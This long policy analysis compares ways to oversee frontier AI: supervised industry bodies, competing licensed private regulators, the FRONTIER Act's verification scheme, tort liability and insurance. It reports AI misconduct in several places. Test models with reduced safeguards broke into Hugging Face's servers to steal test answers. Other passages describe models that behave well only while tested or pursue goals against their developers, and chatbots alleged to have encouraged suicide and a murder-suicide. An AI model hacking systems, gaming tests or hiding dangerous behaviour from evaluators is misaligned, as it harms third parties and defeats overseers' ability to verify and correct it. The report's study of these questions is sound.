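The reply is too strong about funding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, has long funded itself with fees from the banks it supervises. Congress has also let agencies act quickly in particular fields. Since 1984, the Attorney General has been able to place a new drug temporarily under the strictest controls after 30 days' notice, without the usual rulemaking procedure.

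Pay is the best evidence for Thomas's view. Federal financial regulators can pay more than most agencies, but nowhere near $1 million to an ordinary engineer. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, has paid its chief executive several million dollars a year. Congress can therefore allow market pay in a public body, though the authority's main business is selling electricity. No federal regulator appears to have all the features Thomas wants.

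In 2002 Congress got some of these features without letting the industry elect the board. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The SEC appoints its members, and a levy, paid mostly by listed companies, funds it. For years its chair earned more than $600,000 annually. Google lists the Oversight Board among the models for a FARO, but it supports a different design, in which government chooses the governors and industry only pays. An industry body also needs a new statute, so Congress could choose this design just as easily.

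### Five questions the proposals leave open

Six days after Bloomberg's report, the Council on Foreign Relations published a critique by two former government AI officials and a digital policy specialist. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but find five problems that its designers have not solved:

- **Independence:** companies would fund the people judging them, and even a board with a public majority could drift towards the industry's view.
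- **National security:** the body would hold unreleased models from every laboratory, along with findings about how to misuse them, so foreign spies would want to break in.
- **Legitimacy:** other countries might not trust an American body funded by American companies, and the public might not trust one that ignored jobs and privacy.
- **Access and talent:** evaluators can test only what developers let them see, and private companies employ most of the people able to do the testing.
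- **Measurement:** the science of testing frontier models is still unsettled.

A critique in Tech Policy Press raises a related worry about legitimacy, which is that Google's plan helps define what counts as an AI problem. The FARO would deal with national security and public safety, and leave issues such as employment and privacy to other laws. That division is sensible for a specialist regulator, provided someone else has the power to regulate the rest. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, likewise accepts a narrow role for industry bodies but says they cannot replace public oversight.

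Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work among separate institutions. Suppose the public needs to know whether a model gives dangerous help to someone making a virus. A body that takes no industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. An engineering organization such as MLCommons, which runs shared AI benchmarks, would use the companies' money to build common testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would then run the evaluation. The RAND Corporation, a research institute with long experience with classified work, might examine the security risks while a civil liberties group examined the effects on people's rights.

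Developers would have to promise both money and access for several years, including access to unreleased models. A small group of cleared intelligence officials could brief evaluators on current threats but would not write the tests. The public would see a general rating, the developer would get a confidential report, and only officials would see the most dangerous details. The evaluators would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model could soon be out of date.

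This plan better protects against a company shaping the standard it has to meet. But money from outside the industry would probably have to come from government or charities, and government money could bring back the unstable budgets that supporters of an industry body want to avoid. Nguyen and colleagues also say little about who could stop a developer from releasing a model that had done badly in evaluations. A public regulator could do that, using the evaluators' findings as evidence.

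### When an industry body becomes an agency

Closer supervision makes an industry body harder to capture, but it also makes the body more like a government agency. William Birdthistle and Todd Henderson, two law professors, found in *Becoming a Fifth Branch* (2013) that FINRA and similar financial bodies were turning from self-regulatory organizations into quasi-governmental ones. As government takes more control, such a body can lose the flexibility that justified it. Yet the public may not gain the rights it usually has against an agency. For example, the federal Freedom of Information Act doesn't give the public a right to FINRA's internal records.

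The same could happen with Thomas's body, whose supervisor would approve every rule and the budget and could veto governors. He cannot simply remove these controls, because the Constitution limits how much rulemaking power Congress may give a private organization. The controls would also slow the body down. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a disputed FINRA rule, and several new frontier models might appear in that time. An AI statute could set a shorter deadline, but the supervisor would then need enough of its own engineers, hired on government pay, to judge a technical rule quickly.

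## The case for competing private regulators licensed by government

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that several private regulators compete for developers' business. A developer that found its regulator slow or outdated could then switch to another, which it could not do under a supervised industry body with no competitors. Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in December 2019, before Clark co-founded Anthropic, a developer that such regulators would oversee.

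In the current version, Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, want elected governments to make the decisions about values and private companies to work out the technical methods. The scheme has four steps:

1. Government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how often a bank may approve fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
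2. Companies apply for licences as private regulators by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Government requires each developer to hire a licensed regulator, which sets detailed requirements, checks whether the developer meets them and penalizes violations.
4. Government audits the private regulators to make sure that they achieve its goals.

Hadfield and Clark mainly hope that private regulators will develop new technology for regulating, though they could also write rules and send inspectors, as an agency does. For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that constantly samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark think government is unlikely to build such tools itself.

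The scheme resembles several other arrangements, but it divides the work differently.

| | Who sets the goal | Who works out the details | Who checks the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a safety plan | The developer | The developer | An auditor that the developer hires |
| Industry body like FINRA | Congress and the supervising agency | The industry body, with the agency's approval | The industry body |
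| Performance-based regulation | Government | The developer | Government |
| Regulatory market | Government | Competing private regulators | The private regulator that the developer hires |

### Who decides what about biological weapons

A government that wants to stop frontier models from helping people make biological weapons must first decide how much help is too much. It might rule that a model may not raise a biology graduate's chance of completing the necessary steps by more than two percentage points, compared with using a search engine. This is a political decision, because a stricter limit could also stop models from answering vaccine researchers' questions.

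Two companies then apply for licences. One recruits volunteers, gives half of them the model and asks them all to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. The other writes software that sends the model thousands of dangerous questions and checks samples of real conversations. Each company must convince officials that its method can determine whether a model stays within the limit.

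The developer picks one of the two private regulators and pays it. If the model exceeds the limit, that regulator can demand stronger filters or a later release. The developer cannot change the limit, and officials do not have to design the experiment.

### Why competition might produce better tests

Like an industry body, a private regulator could pay market salaries. It could also keep the profit from a better method. If it cut a six-week test to one week without missing anything, it could win customers from slower rivals. It could hold licences in several countries and spread the cost of its tools among them. Hadfield and Clark add that governments could agree to accept tests by one another's licensed regulators. They note that in 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, argued for a market in AI testing companies.

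A developer mostly wants quick, cheap approval. It would like a test that finds dangers faster, but it might also like one that misses them. Competition between private regulators therefore improves safety only if lax regulators lose money, and the main way for government to ensure this is to threaten to revoke their licences.

Suppose a private regulator can earn an extra $5 million by going easy on a developer, because it spends less on testing and keeps the developer as a customer. Its licence is worth $40 million in future profits. If *p* is the chance that government catches it and withdraws the licence, its expected loss is *p* × $40 million. Going easy becomes unprofitable when that loss exceeds $5 million, so *p* has to be more than 5/40, or 12.5 per cent.

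The threshold depends on how profitable private regulation is. If competition reduced the value of the licence to $10 million, government would have to catch more than half of lax regulators. Government therefore needs enough competition to encourage better methods, but not so much that private regulators have little to lose. It could also make each regulator put down a deposit, which the regulator would lose along with its licence. A $30 million deposit would bring the threshold back to 12.5 per cent.

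### Rewarding private regulators

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han examined how government should reward private regulators. They used evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy the most successful ones. In their model, AI companies can gain by cutting corners on safety, and private regulators choose whether to invest in better ways of catching them. Companies can adjust their behaviour in response to the regulators' effort.

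One possible reward is a bounty for catching unsafe behaviour. Suppose good testing equipment costs a regulator $3 million a year and each bounty is worth $10 million. The equipment pays for itself while companies are careless. Once companies learn that they will get caught, they behave safely and there are no more bounties to collect. The regulator then saves $3 million a year by getting rid of the equipment, and companies can become careless again without being caught.

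Bova and colleagues recommend rewarding the regulator unless government finds that it missed something it should have caught. With the same numbers, the regulator would receive $10 million every year but lose it if government found such a failure. If only a regulator without the equipment would miss anything, buying the equipment would pay when government had more than a 30 per cent chance of discovering the failure.

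This is a theoretical result, so it cannot show how real companies would respond. It also assumes that government sometimes discovers what a private regulator missed, which is hard to do for frontier AI.

### Voluntary certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a voluntary market for private regulators in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. In return, people could not sue a certified developer under tort law, the law of compensation for harm, over its customers' misuse of its models. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

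Private regulators would oversee each company as a whole, because its models change too often to certify one at a time. They could examine how a company secures its models, watches for illegal requests and researches ways to control AI. They could also pass safety information between rival companies, with less antitrust risk than if the companies shared it directly.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. If the model instead attacked the hospital on its own during a test, no customer would have misused it, so the developer should still be liable.

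The exchange can leave victims without compensation, because the hospital may never find the criminal, who may in any case have no money. The developer would also have less reason to fix a danger that its certifier had missed, since it would not have to pay for the damage. A legislature could withdraw the protection from a developer that hid information or ignored a danger it discovered later. But a court would then have to examine what the developer knew, and avoiding such lawsuits is much of what the developer gains by joining.

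It is also hard to know whether the exchange is fair, because courts have not settled how far developers are responsible for their customers' crimes. If courts rarely hold developers liable, the protection is worth little and few will seek certification. If they often do, developers will join but victims will give up a lot. In either case, a developer could refuse oversight by not seeking certification.

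Ball accepts that no scheme will control all AI development and aims for "a modicum of order". This argument was stronger in early 2025, when the United States had almost no law written for frontier AI. California and New York have since passed laws that bind large developers without giving them legal protection in return.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed an exchange much like Ball's. It would have let the state's Attorney General designate private certifiers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

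The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes states building voluntary markets to address everyday risks, such as a chatbot that might encourage a teenager to self-harm. It argues that catastrophic risks are too serious for verification to be optional.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, and would have required each to hire at least one independent verification organization licensed by CAISI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

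According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had been introduced as a single bill. The sponsors therefore split it up and put most of its rules for catastrophic risk into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July.

Under the July bill, an auditor checks whether a developer kept its promises, while a verification organization judges whether the promises and precautions are good enough.

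| July 2026 text | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need it | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| What it examines | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework | Whether the framework, management, monitoring and precautions are adequate |
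| Who does it | A qualified outside auditor, who needs no licence | An organization licensed by the Commerce Department |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |

The largest developers would need both. In either case, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Verification would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, so it could have applied to the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

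Suppose a verification organization finds that a developer's filters against cyberattacks are too weak. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommended changes. The organization then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate, and the developer must pass that opinion to the Commerce Department. If the organization instead finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

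The organization would have less power than a private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, because it could recommend changes but could not order them or fine the developer. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, but it requires the department to write regulations on when corrective action becomes compulsory.

### How the July bill defines acceptable risk

The bill also departs from Hadfield and Clark on who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner, CAISI would have set the standard with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. The July bill contains a formula under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

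Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion but might help someone start an epidemic that would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the precautions are acceptable, but a chance of one in 100 raises the expected loss to $100 billion and makes them unacceptable. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart for a frontier model, so the result would depend on the judgment of the organization making the estimate.

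Officials would keep some control. Each applicant for a licence would have to submit its proposed tests and measures, and the department could license it only if it found every part of that plan adequate. The department would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments. It could use these powers to set a firm limit on, for example, help with biological weapons. If it didn't, private organizations would make much of the decision that Hadfield and Clark wanted to leave to government.

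### What the Commerce Department could order

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verification organizations and could demand an extra assessment at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger that the model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from one of a few causes, such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

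The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, effective as soon as the developer received it and lasting up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the department would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

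No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would therefore know which procedure to expect, unlike in June, when the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. The Secretary, however, could not use these orders against a danger that was serious but not yet imminent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, counts this limit among the bill's strengths.

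Trahan has since moved towards a stronger regulator. On 19 November she outlined a revision that would expand independent verification and let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). It would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that by the end of the month she had published a summary but not the full text.

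### Whether a handful of customers can sustain a market

About five companies would need a verification organization under the July bill, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. If each paid $20 million a year, the market would total $100 million a year. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million for a good AI engineer, that would pay for 100 engineers and nothing else. Four competing organizations would have about 25 engineers each, and each would have to build similar testing tools.

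A private regulator would have so few customers that losing one could ruin it. The government might also hesitate to withdraw a regulator's licence if no other regulator had room for its developers, which would weaken the threat that is supposed to prevent laxity.

There might also be no market for some time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not have to hire a licensed organization until at least a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a customer. If no organization qualified, they would never have to hire one. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many organizations exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out, but the reports alone would not end a shortage.

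Hadfield and Clark's original scheme has a better chance of attracting enough customers because it covers banks, employers and carmakers as well as frontier developers. A company that tested AI for hundreds of banks could afford to lose one frontier developer as a customer. Licences in several countries would help less, since the same few companies build most frontier models. Expanding verification, as Trahan proposes, could bring in more developers.

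The July bill makes it harder in one respect for a verification organization to diversify its customers, because it requires the organization to be independent of the AI industry. If the organization earned most of its money from smaller AI companies, it would depend less on any one developer but more on the industry as a whole. Customers in banking or healthcare would threaten its independence less. If the frontier market remained this small, a single public tester might make better use of scarce engineers.

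### Shopping for the mildest regulator

Developers might also choose whichever verifier demands the least. If one verifier required three months of testing and another accepted two weeks, a developer racing to release a model would have reason to prefer the second. Even a conscientious verifier may relax its demands after losing a few customers to more lenient competitors.

The sponsors have tried to prevent this. The July bill would require the department to withdraw an organization's licence if, for example:

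- it departed from its approved plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- it lost its independence from the AI industry;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- a model that it had verified failed to meet the standard for acceptable risk.

In the last case, the organization could keep its licence by showing that it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer had not carried out. This is close to what Bova and colleagues recommend, because the organization gets paid whether or not it finds a danger and loses its licence for missing one. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification and where Ball was a fellow, praises the bill for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard.

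The threat of losing a licence matters more because the bill would protect licensed organizations from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the organization's willful misconduct had caused it. This protection might persuade companies to enter a business in which one mistake could bankrupt them, but lawsuits would do little to deter carelessness.

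The July bill does not directly stop a developer from dismissing a strict verifier and hiring a mild one. The department could use its rulemaking power to require fixed terms of several years and a confidential report from any dismissed verifier. It could also assign verifiers to developers. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more honestly when factories no longer chose and paid them. But assignment would remove the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark expect to produce better methods. Government could restore some of that competition by assigning more work to the organizations with the most accurate tests.

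### Government still has to measure the outcome

All of these safeguards depend on somebody noticing that a private regulator has failed. With bank fraud, officials can count the fraudulent transactions that each regulator's customers approved. Catastrophes are too rare to compare regulators this way. Suppose lax verification creates a one in 100 chance of disaster each year. A lax regulator would still have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one, and its record would then look the same as a careful rival's.

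If government waited for a disaster, its chance of catching the lax organization in any year would be 1 per cent, far below the break-even chance of 12.5 per cent in the earlier example. Government therefore has to check the organization's work. If officials repeated a quarter of its assessments and recognized laxity half the time, their chance of catching it would only reach the break-even level. Repeating half of the assessments would raise the chance to 25 per cent. The July bill would let the Under Secretary order such checks, and officials could make many of them for frontier models because there would be so few reports.

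Officials could also test the verifiers directly, for example by secretly giving a model a known dangerous ability and seeing which verifiers found it. This would let government compare testing methods before anyone got hurt. It would work less well for dangers that officials did not know how to create or recognize, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being tested.

Employees could report problems that neither a verifier nor an official had seen. The June draft would have banned developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, but the July bill has no such provision. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

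Licensing private regulators would reduce the number of tests government has to run, but government would still need staff who can recognize a bad test. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, fees from developers and verifiers, and higher pay for technical experts. The July bill authorizes no budget for the new Under Secretary, and its only fees would cover the cost of registering developers.

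## The case for courts, liability and insurance

Supporters of liability would rely less on what officials know. A developer that has to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it, and nobody in government needs to know what that is.

Suppose a developer expects its tests of a hacking model to lead to $10 million in claims. Better filters would cost $3 million and cut the expected claims by $2 million, while a more secure test environment would cost $1 million and cut them by $4 million. The developer will build the environment and skip the filters. A regulator would need to get these figures from the developer to make the same choice.

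Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem with frontier AI, which is that developers gain from building it while other people bear much of the risk. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until government regulates properly.

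### Documents that lawsuits bring to light

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose as a non-profit. At the trial in May 2026, jurors saw emails, diary entries and private text messages. Witnesses, including two former board members, described concerns about whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was truthful, according to WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, but by then the evidence was public.

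A lawsuit can uncover evidence, such as a diary, that a safety inspector might never have asked for. But it reveals only what is relevant to the claim, and the judge in Musk's case said early on that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers. Companies can also ask a court to keep documents secret, or settle before a trial.

### One accident under three rules

What a claimant must prove depends heavily on which legal rule applies, as the attack on Hugging Face illustrates. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities, and the models broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test. Weil noted in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that Hugging Face did not seem inclined to sue. But suppose it sued to recover $2 million in repair costs.

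**Negligence** requires proof that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence. Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI should not have reduced the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it needed to learn what the models could do without them. The court would have to decide what reasonable care means in a field where even developers cannot verify that a model will behave as intended.

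This weakens the claim that liability can work without anyone in government knowing the right precaution. Under negligence, a judge and jury have to know it, or at least recognize it when an expert witness describes it.

If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained that person carefully. The law does not treat a model as an employee. Legislators could change that, but Weil points out that employers are not liable for everything their employees do. A nightclub is liable when its bouncer is too rough at the door, but not when he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Under an employer-style rule, OpenAI would probably be liable for a model that broke the law to complete its assigned task, but not for one pursuing a goal that it had picked up in training against OpenAI's wishes. The rule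 would therefore not cover some of the accidents that safety researchers fear most.

**Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Hugging Face would have to show that the model was a product, that it had a defect and that the defect caused the damage. For a design defect, many states would also require proof that a safer design was practical. Product liability fits the accident badly because OpenAI was testing the models and had not sold them in that form. It also rarely covers purely financial losses. It would fit better if a customer had bought an agent that then injured someone.

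**Strict liability** applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The blaster pays for damage from flying debris even after taking every reasonable precaution. *Your AI Breaks It?* (Weil) puts frontier AI in the same category as dynamite and pet tigers. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), written after the OpenAI attacks, reaches a similar conclusion because developers themselves describe dangers that no safeguard fully removes. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the user running it might both be liable for the whole loss, so a victim could collect from either.

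| Rule | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, which caused the damage | Courts have no settled standard of care for testing a frontier model |
| Product liability | The model was a defective product, and the defect caused the damage | OpenAI was testing the models, not selling them in that form |
| Strict liability | The test was an abnormally dangerous activity, and its danger caused the damage | A court would have to extend the category to AI |

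Strict liability comes closest to the original promise, because the court does not have to decide which precautions OpenAI should have taken. But courts seldom apply it to common activities, and millions of people use AI models every day. Testing a hacking model with reduced safeguards is a better candidate for strict liability than helping someone with homework.

### When liability works better than regulation

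Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard comparison long before frontier AI existed. On the four factors identified by Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, liability works better than regulation when:

- companies know more than officials about the risks and how to reduce them;
- companies can pay for all the harm they might cause;
- victims are likely to sue the company responsible;
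- trials after accidents cost less than supervising everybody all the time.

The first factor favours liability for frontier AI, since developers know far more than officials do. The next two favour regulation for the worst harms, because a company could not pay for the damage from a global epidemic, and the victims might never learn that a model had helped the person who started it. The fourth favours liability less than it does for car accidents, because supervising a handful of laboratories would cost far less than supervising millions of drivers.

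Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone is too blunt because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability alone is too weak because some companies escape lawsuits or cannot pay. When the two are combined, the regulator can set a minimum for everyone, while the prospect of lawsuits encourages a developer with unusually dangerous models to do more.

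### Harm larger than the company

A developer can't pay more in damages than it is worth, even if a court orders it to, so its expected liability can be much smaller than the expected harm. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If the developer is worth $50 billion, it expects to pay at most 1 per cent of that, or $0.5 billion, which is 5 per cent of the expected harm.

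Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk at a cost of $2 billion. It would save the public $5 billion on average, but the developer only $0.25 billion in expected damages, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects the care that companies take.

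Strict liability can be the weaker rule in this situation. Under strict liability, the developer would still refuse a $0.4 billion safeguard, because it would save only $0.25 billion. Under negligence, installing the safeguard could free the developer from all liability and save the full $0.5 billion, so the developer would buy it. This works only if the court knows that reasonable care includes that safeguard.

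Some real developers are much larger. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion around the time of Musk's trial, so on paper it could pay for most of a trillion-dollar disaster. But much of that value comes from expected future profits, and a disaster would wipe out many of those profits, so victims would probably collect far less.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a smaller accident showed that a developer was also risking a catastrophe, the developer would owe punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation.

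For example, suppose each test in an insecure environment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to the public is $10 million per test. Suppose each test also has a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller escape that causes $5 million of damage. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages after every smaller escape, the developer would expect to pay an average of $10 million in punitive damages per test, and would have a reason to spend up to about that much per test to remove the danger.

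The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes the rest of his scheme. Developers would face strict liability and would have to carry insurance, with the required amount rising as models gained dangerous capabilities. The insurance would help ensure developers could pay a large award. It would also give insurers some of a regulator's power, since a developer that nobody would insure could not legally go ahead.

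The scheme has several weaknesses, some of which Weil acknowledges. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says that American law currently limits punitive damages severely. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, but the award in the example is 200 times.

The court would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance in the example were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $10 billion instead of $1 billion. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide what precautions a developer should have taken, but estimating this chance to set punitive damages is just as hard.

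Weil also concedes that the threat of damages deters large accidents only when they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. If smaller escapes happened in only 1 test in 10,000, the award would have to be $100 billion, twice what the developer in the example is worth. A model that behaved well until it was sure of succeeding might cause no small accidents at all.

Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. A company could train its model not to attack small websites while leaving the test environment insecure. Weil acknowledged this danger in a reply to a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would have courts base punitive damages on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. This is sensible in principle, but courts would have to estimate yet another quantity.

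Ball, who proposed voluntary certification, considers tort liability inadequate as the framework for governing the transition to advanced AI, though he does not reject it. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization where Weil also works, supports liability but has warned Congress that courts may adapt slowly because they can rule only on the cases before them. A dispute over one model might take years to reach an appeals court, and the developer could have replaced the model several times by then.

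Too much liability can also drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines led several American manufacturers to stop making them. In 1986, Congress responded by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. A similar fund for AI accidents would pay victims quickly, but a flat tax would give careful developers no advantage over careless ones.

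### How insurers could make developers safer

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reason to prevent them. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. An AI insurer could similarly examine how a developer isolates its tests, and refuse to pay if the developer turned off its monitoring.

An insurer could also use its prices to encourage safer practices. Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of facing a $100 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $2 million a year and charges $3 million to cover its own costs and profit. If a more secure test environment cut the chance to 1 per cent, the insurer could charge $2 million. The developer would save $1 million a year in premiums, without having to wait for an accident to see the benefit.

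Insurance can also make a developer more careless, because the insurer pays for the losses. Insurers usually deal with this by making the customer pay part of the loss. In this example, the developer might pay the first $10 million of any claim.

These methods work best when an insurer can base its prices on many past claims. Frontier AI has produced few, and none from a catastrophe. One faulty model could also hurt thousands of customers on the same day, whereas most house fires happen independently. An insurer that covered many businesses using that model could face all their claims at once.

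The insurance market reflected these problems in 2026. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest lets an insurer refuse claims arising from the technology, whether for injury, property damage or harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted an even wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

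Other companies have sold insurance designed for AI. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has offered policies since 2018 that pay when an AI product performs worse than its maker promised. Armilla, a start-up backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, tests a customer's AI tools and insures against losses if they later perform badly. Such policies suit losses like a refund that a shop's chatbot promised by mistake.

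Current insurance policies are far too small for the catastrophes in Weil's proposal. Press reports in 2025 put OpenAI's cover for AI risks at up to $300 million, which is 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. Weil accepts that some harm would exceed "any plausible insurance policy".

One way to increase coverage is to pool liability, as the nuclear industry does. American law requires the owner of a large nuclear plant to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to roughly $16 billion in total. This gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. But the law also caps what the industry has to pay, so the public still bears part of the risk of the largest accidents. An AI pool would have only a few developers to share the cost, and the same flaw might affect several of them.

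### Deaths that families blame on chatbots

The best-known lawsuits against AI developers involve people who died after long conversations with chatbots. These lawsuits have tested whether a chatbot counts as a product under product liability law, which developed around physical goods.

The clearest early ruling came in a Florida case brought by Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges don't have to follow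 it.

OpenAI faces a similar claim from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that gave their son instructions for suicide. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company says his misuse of the service caused or contributed to his death. Its terms forbid users from seeking advice on self-harm. OpenAI also says he had thought about suicide since he was 11 and had told people close to him but got no help.

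Both parts of this defence matter for other cases. A manufacturer normally has to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a rule against asking about suicide suggests that OpenAI knew some users would ask. The second part concerns causation. Even if ChatGPT was badly designed, the family has to show that the design contributed to his death.

That second argument may be harder to use against the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they say he had no history of mental illness. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that OpenAI alerted no one. They want damages and limits on children's access until the product's safety has been independently verified. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the suit on 16 October,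 along with two others over mental health harms.

In another case, the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and Adams's estate sued in a California court. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that the California suit was not sufficient reason to dismiss the federal one, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The Adams case has since joined a dozen others in California.

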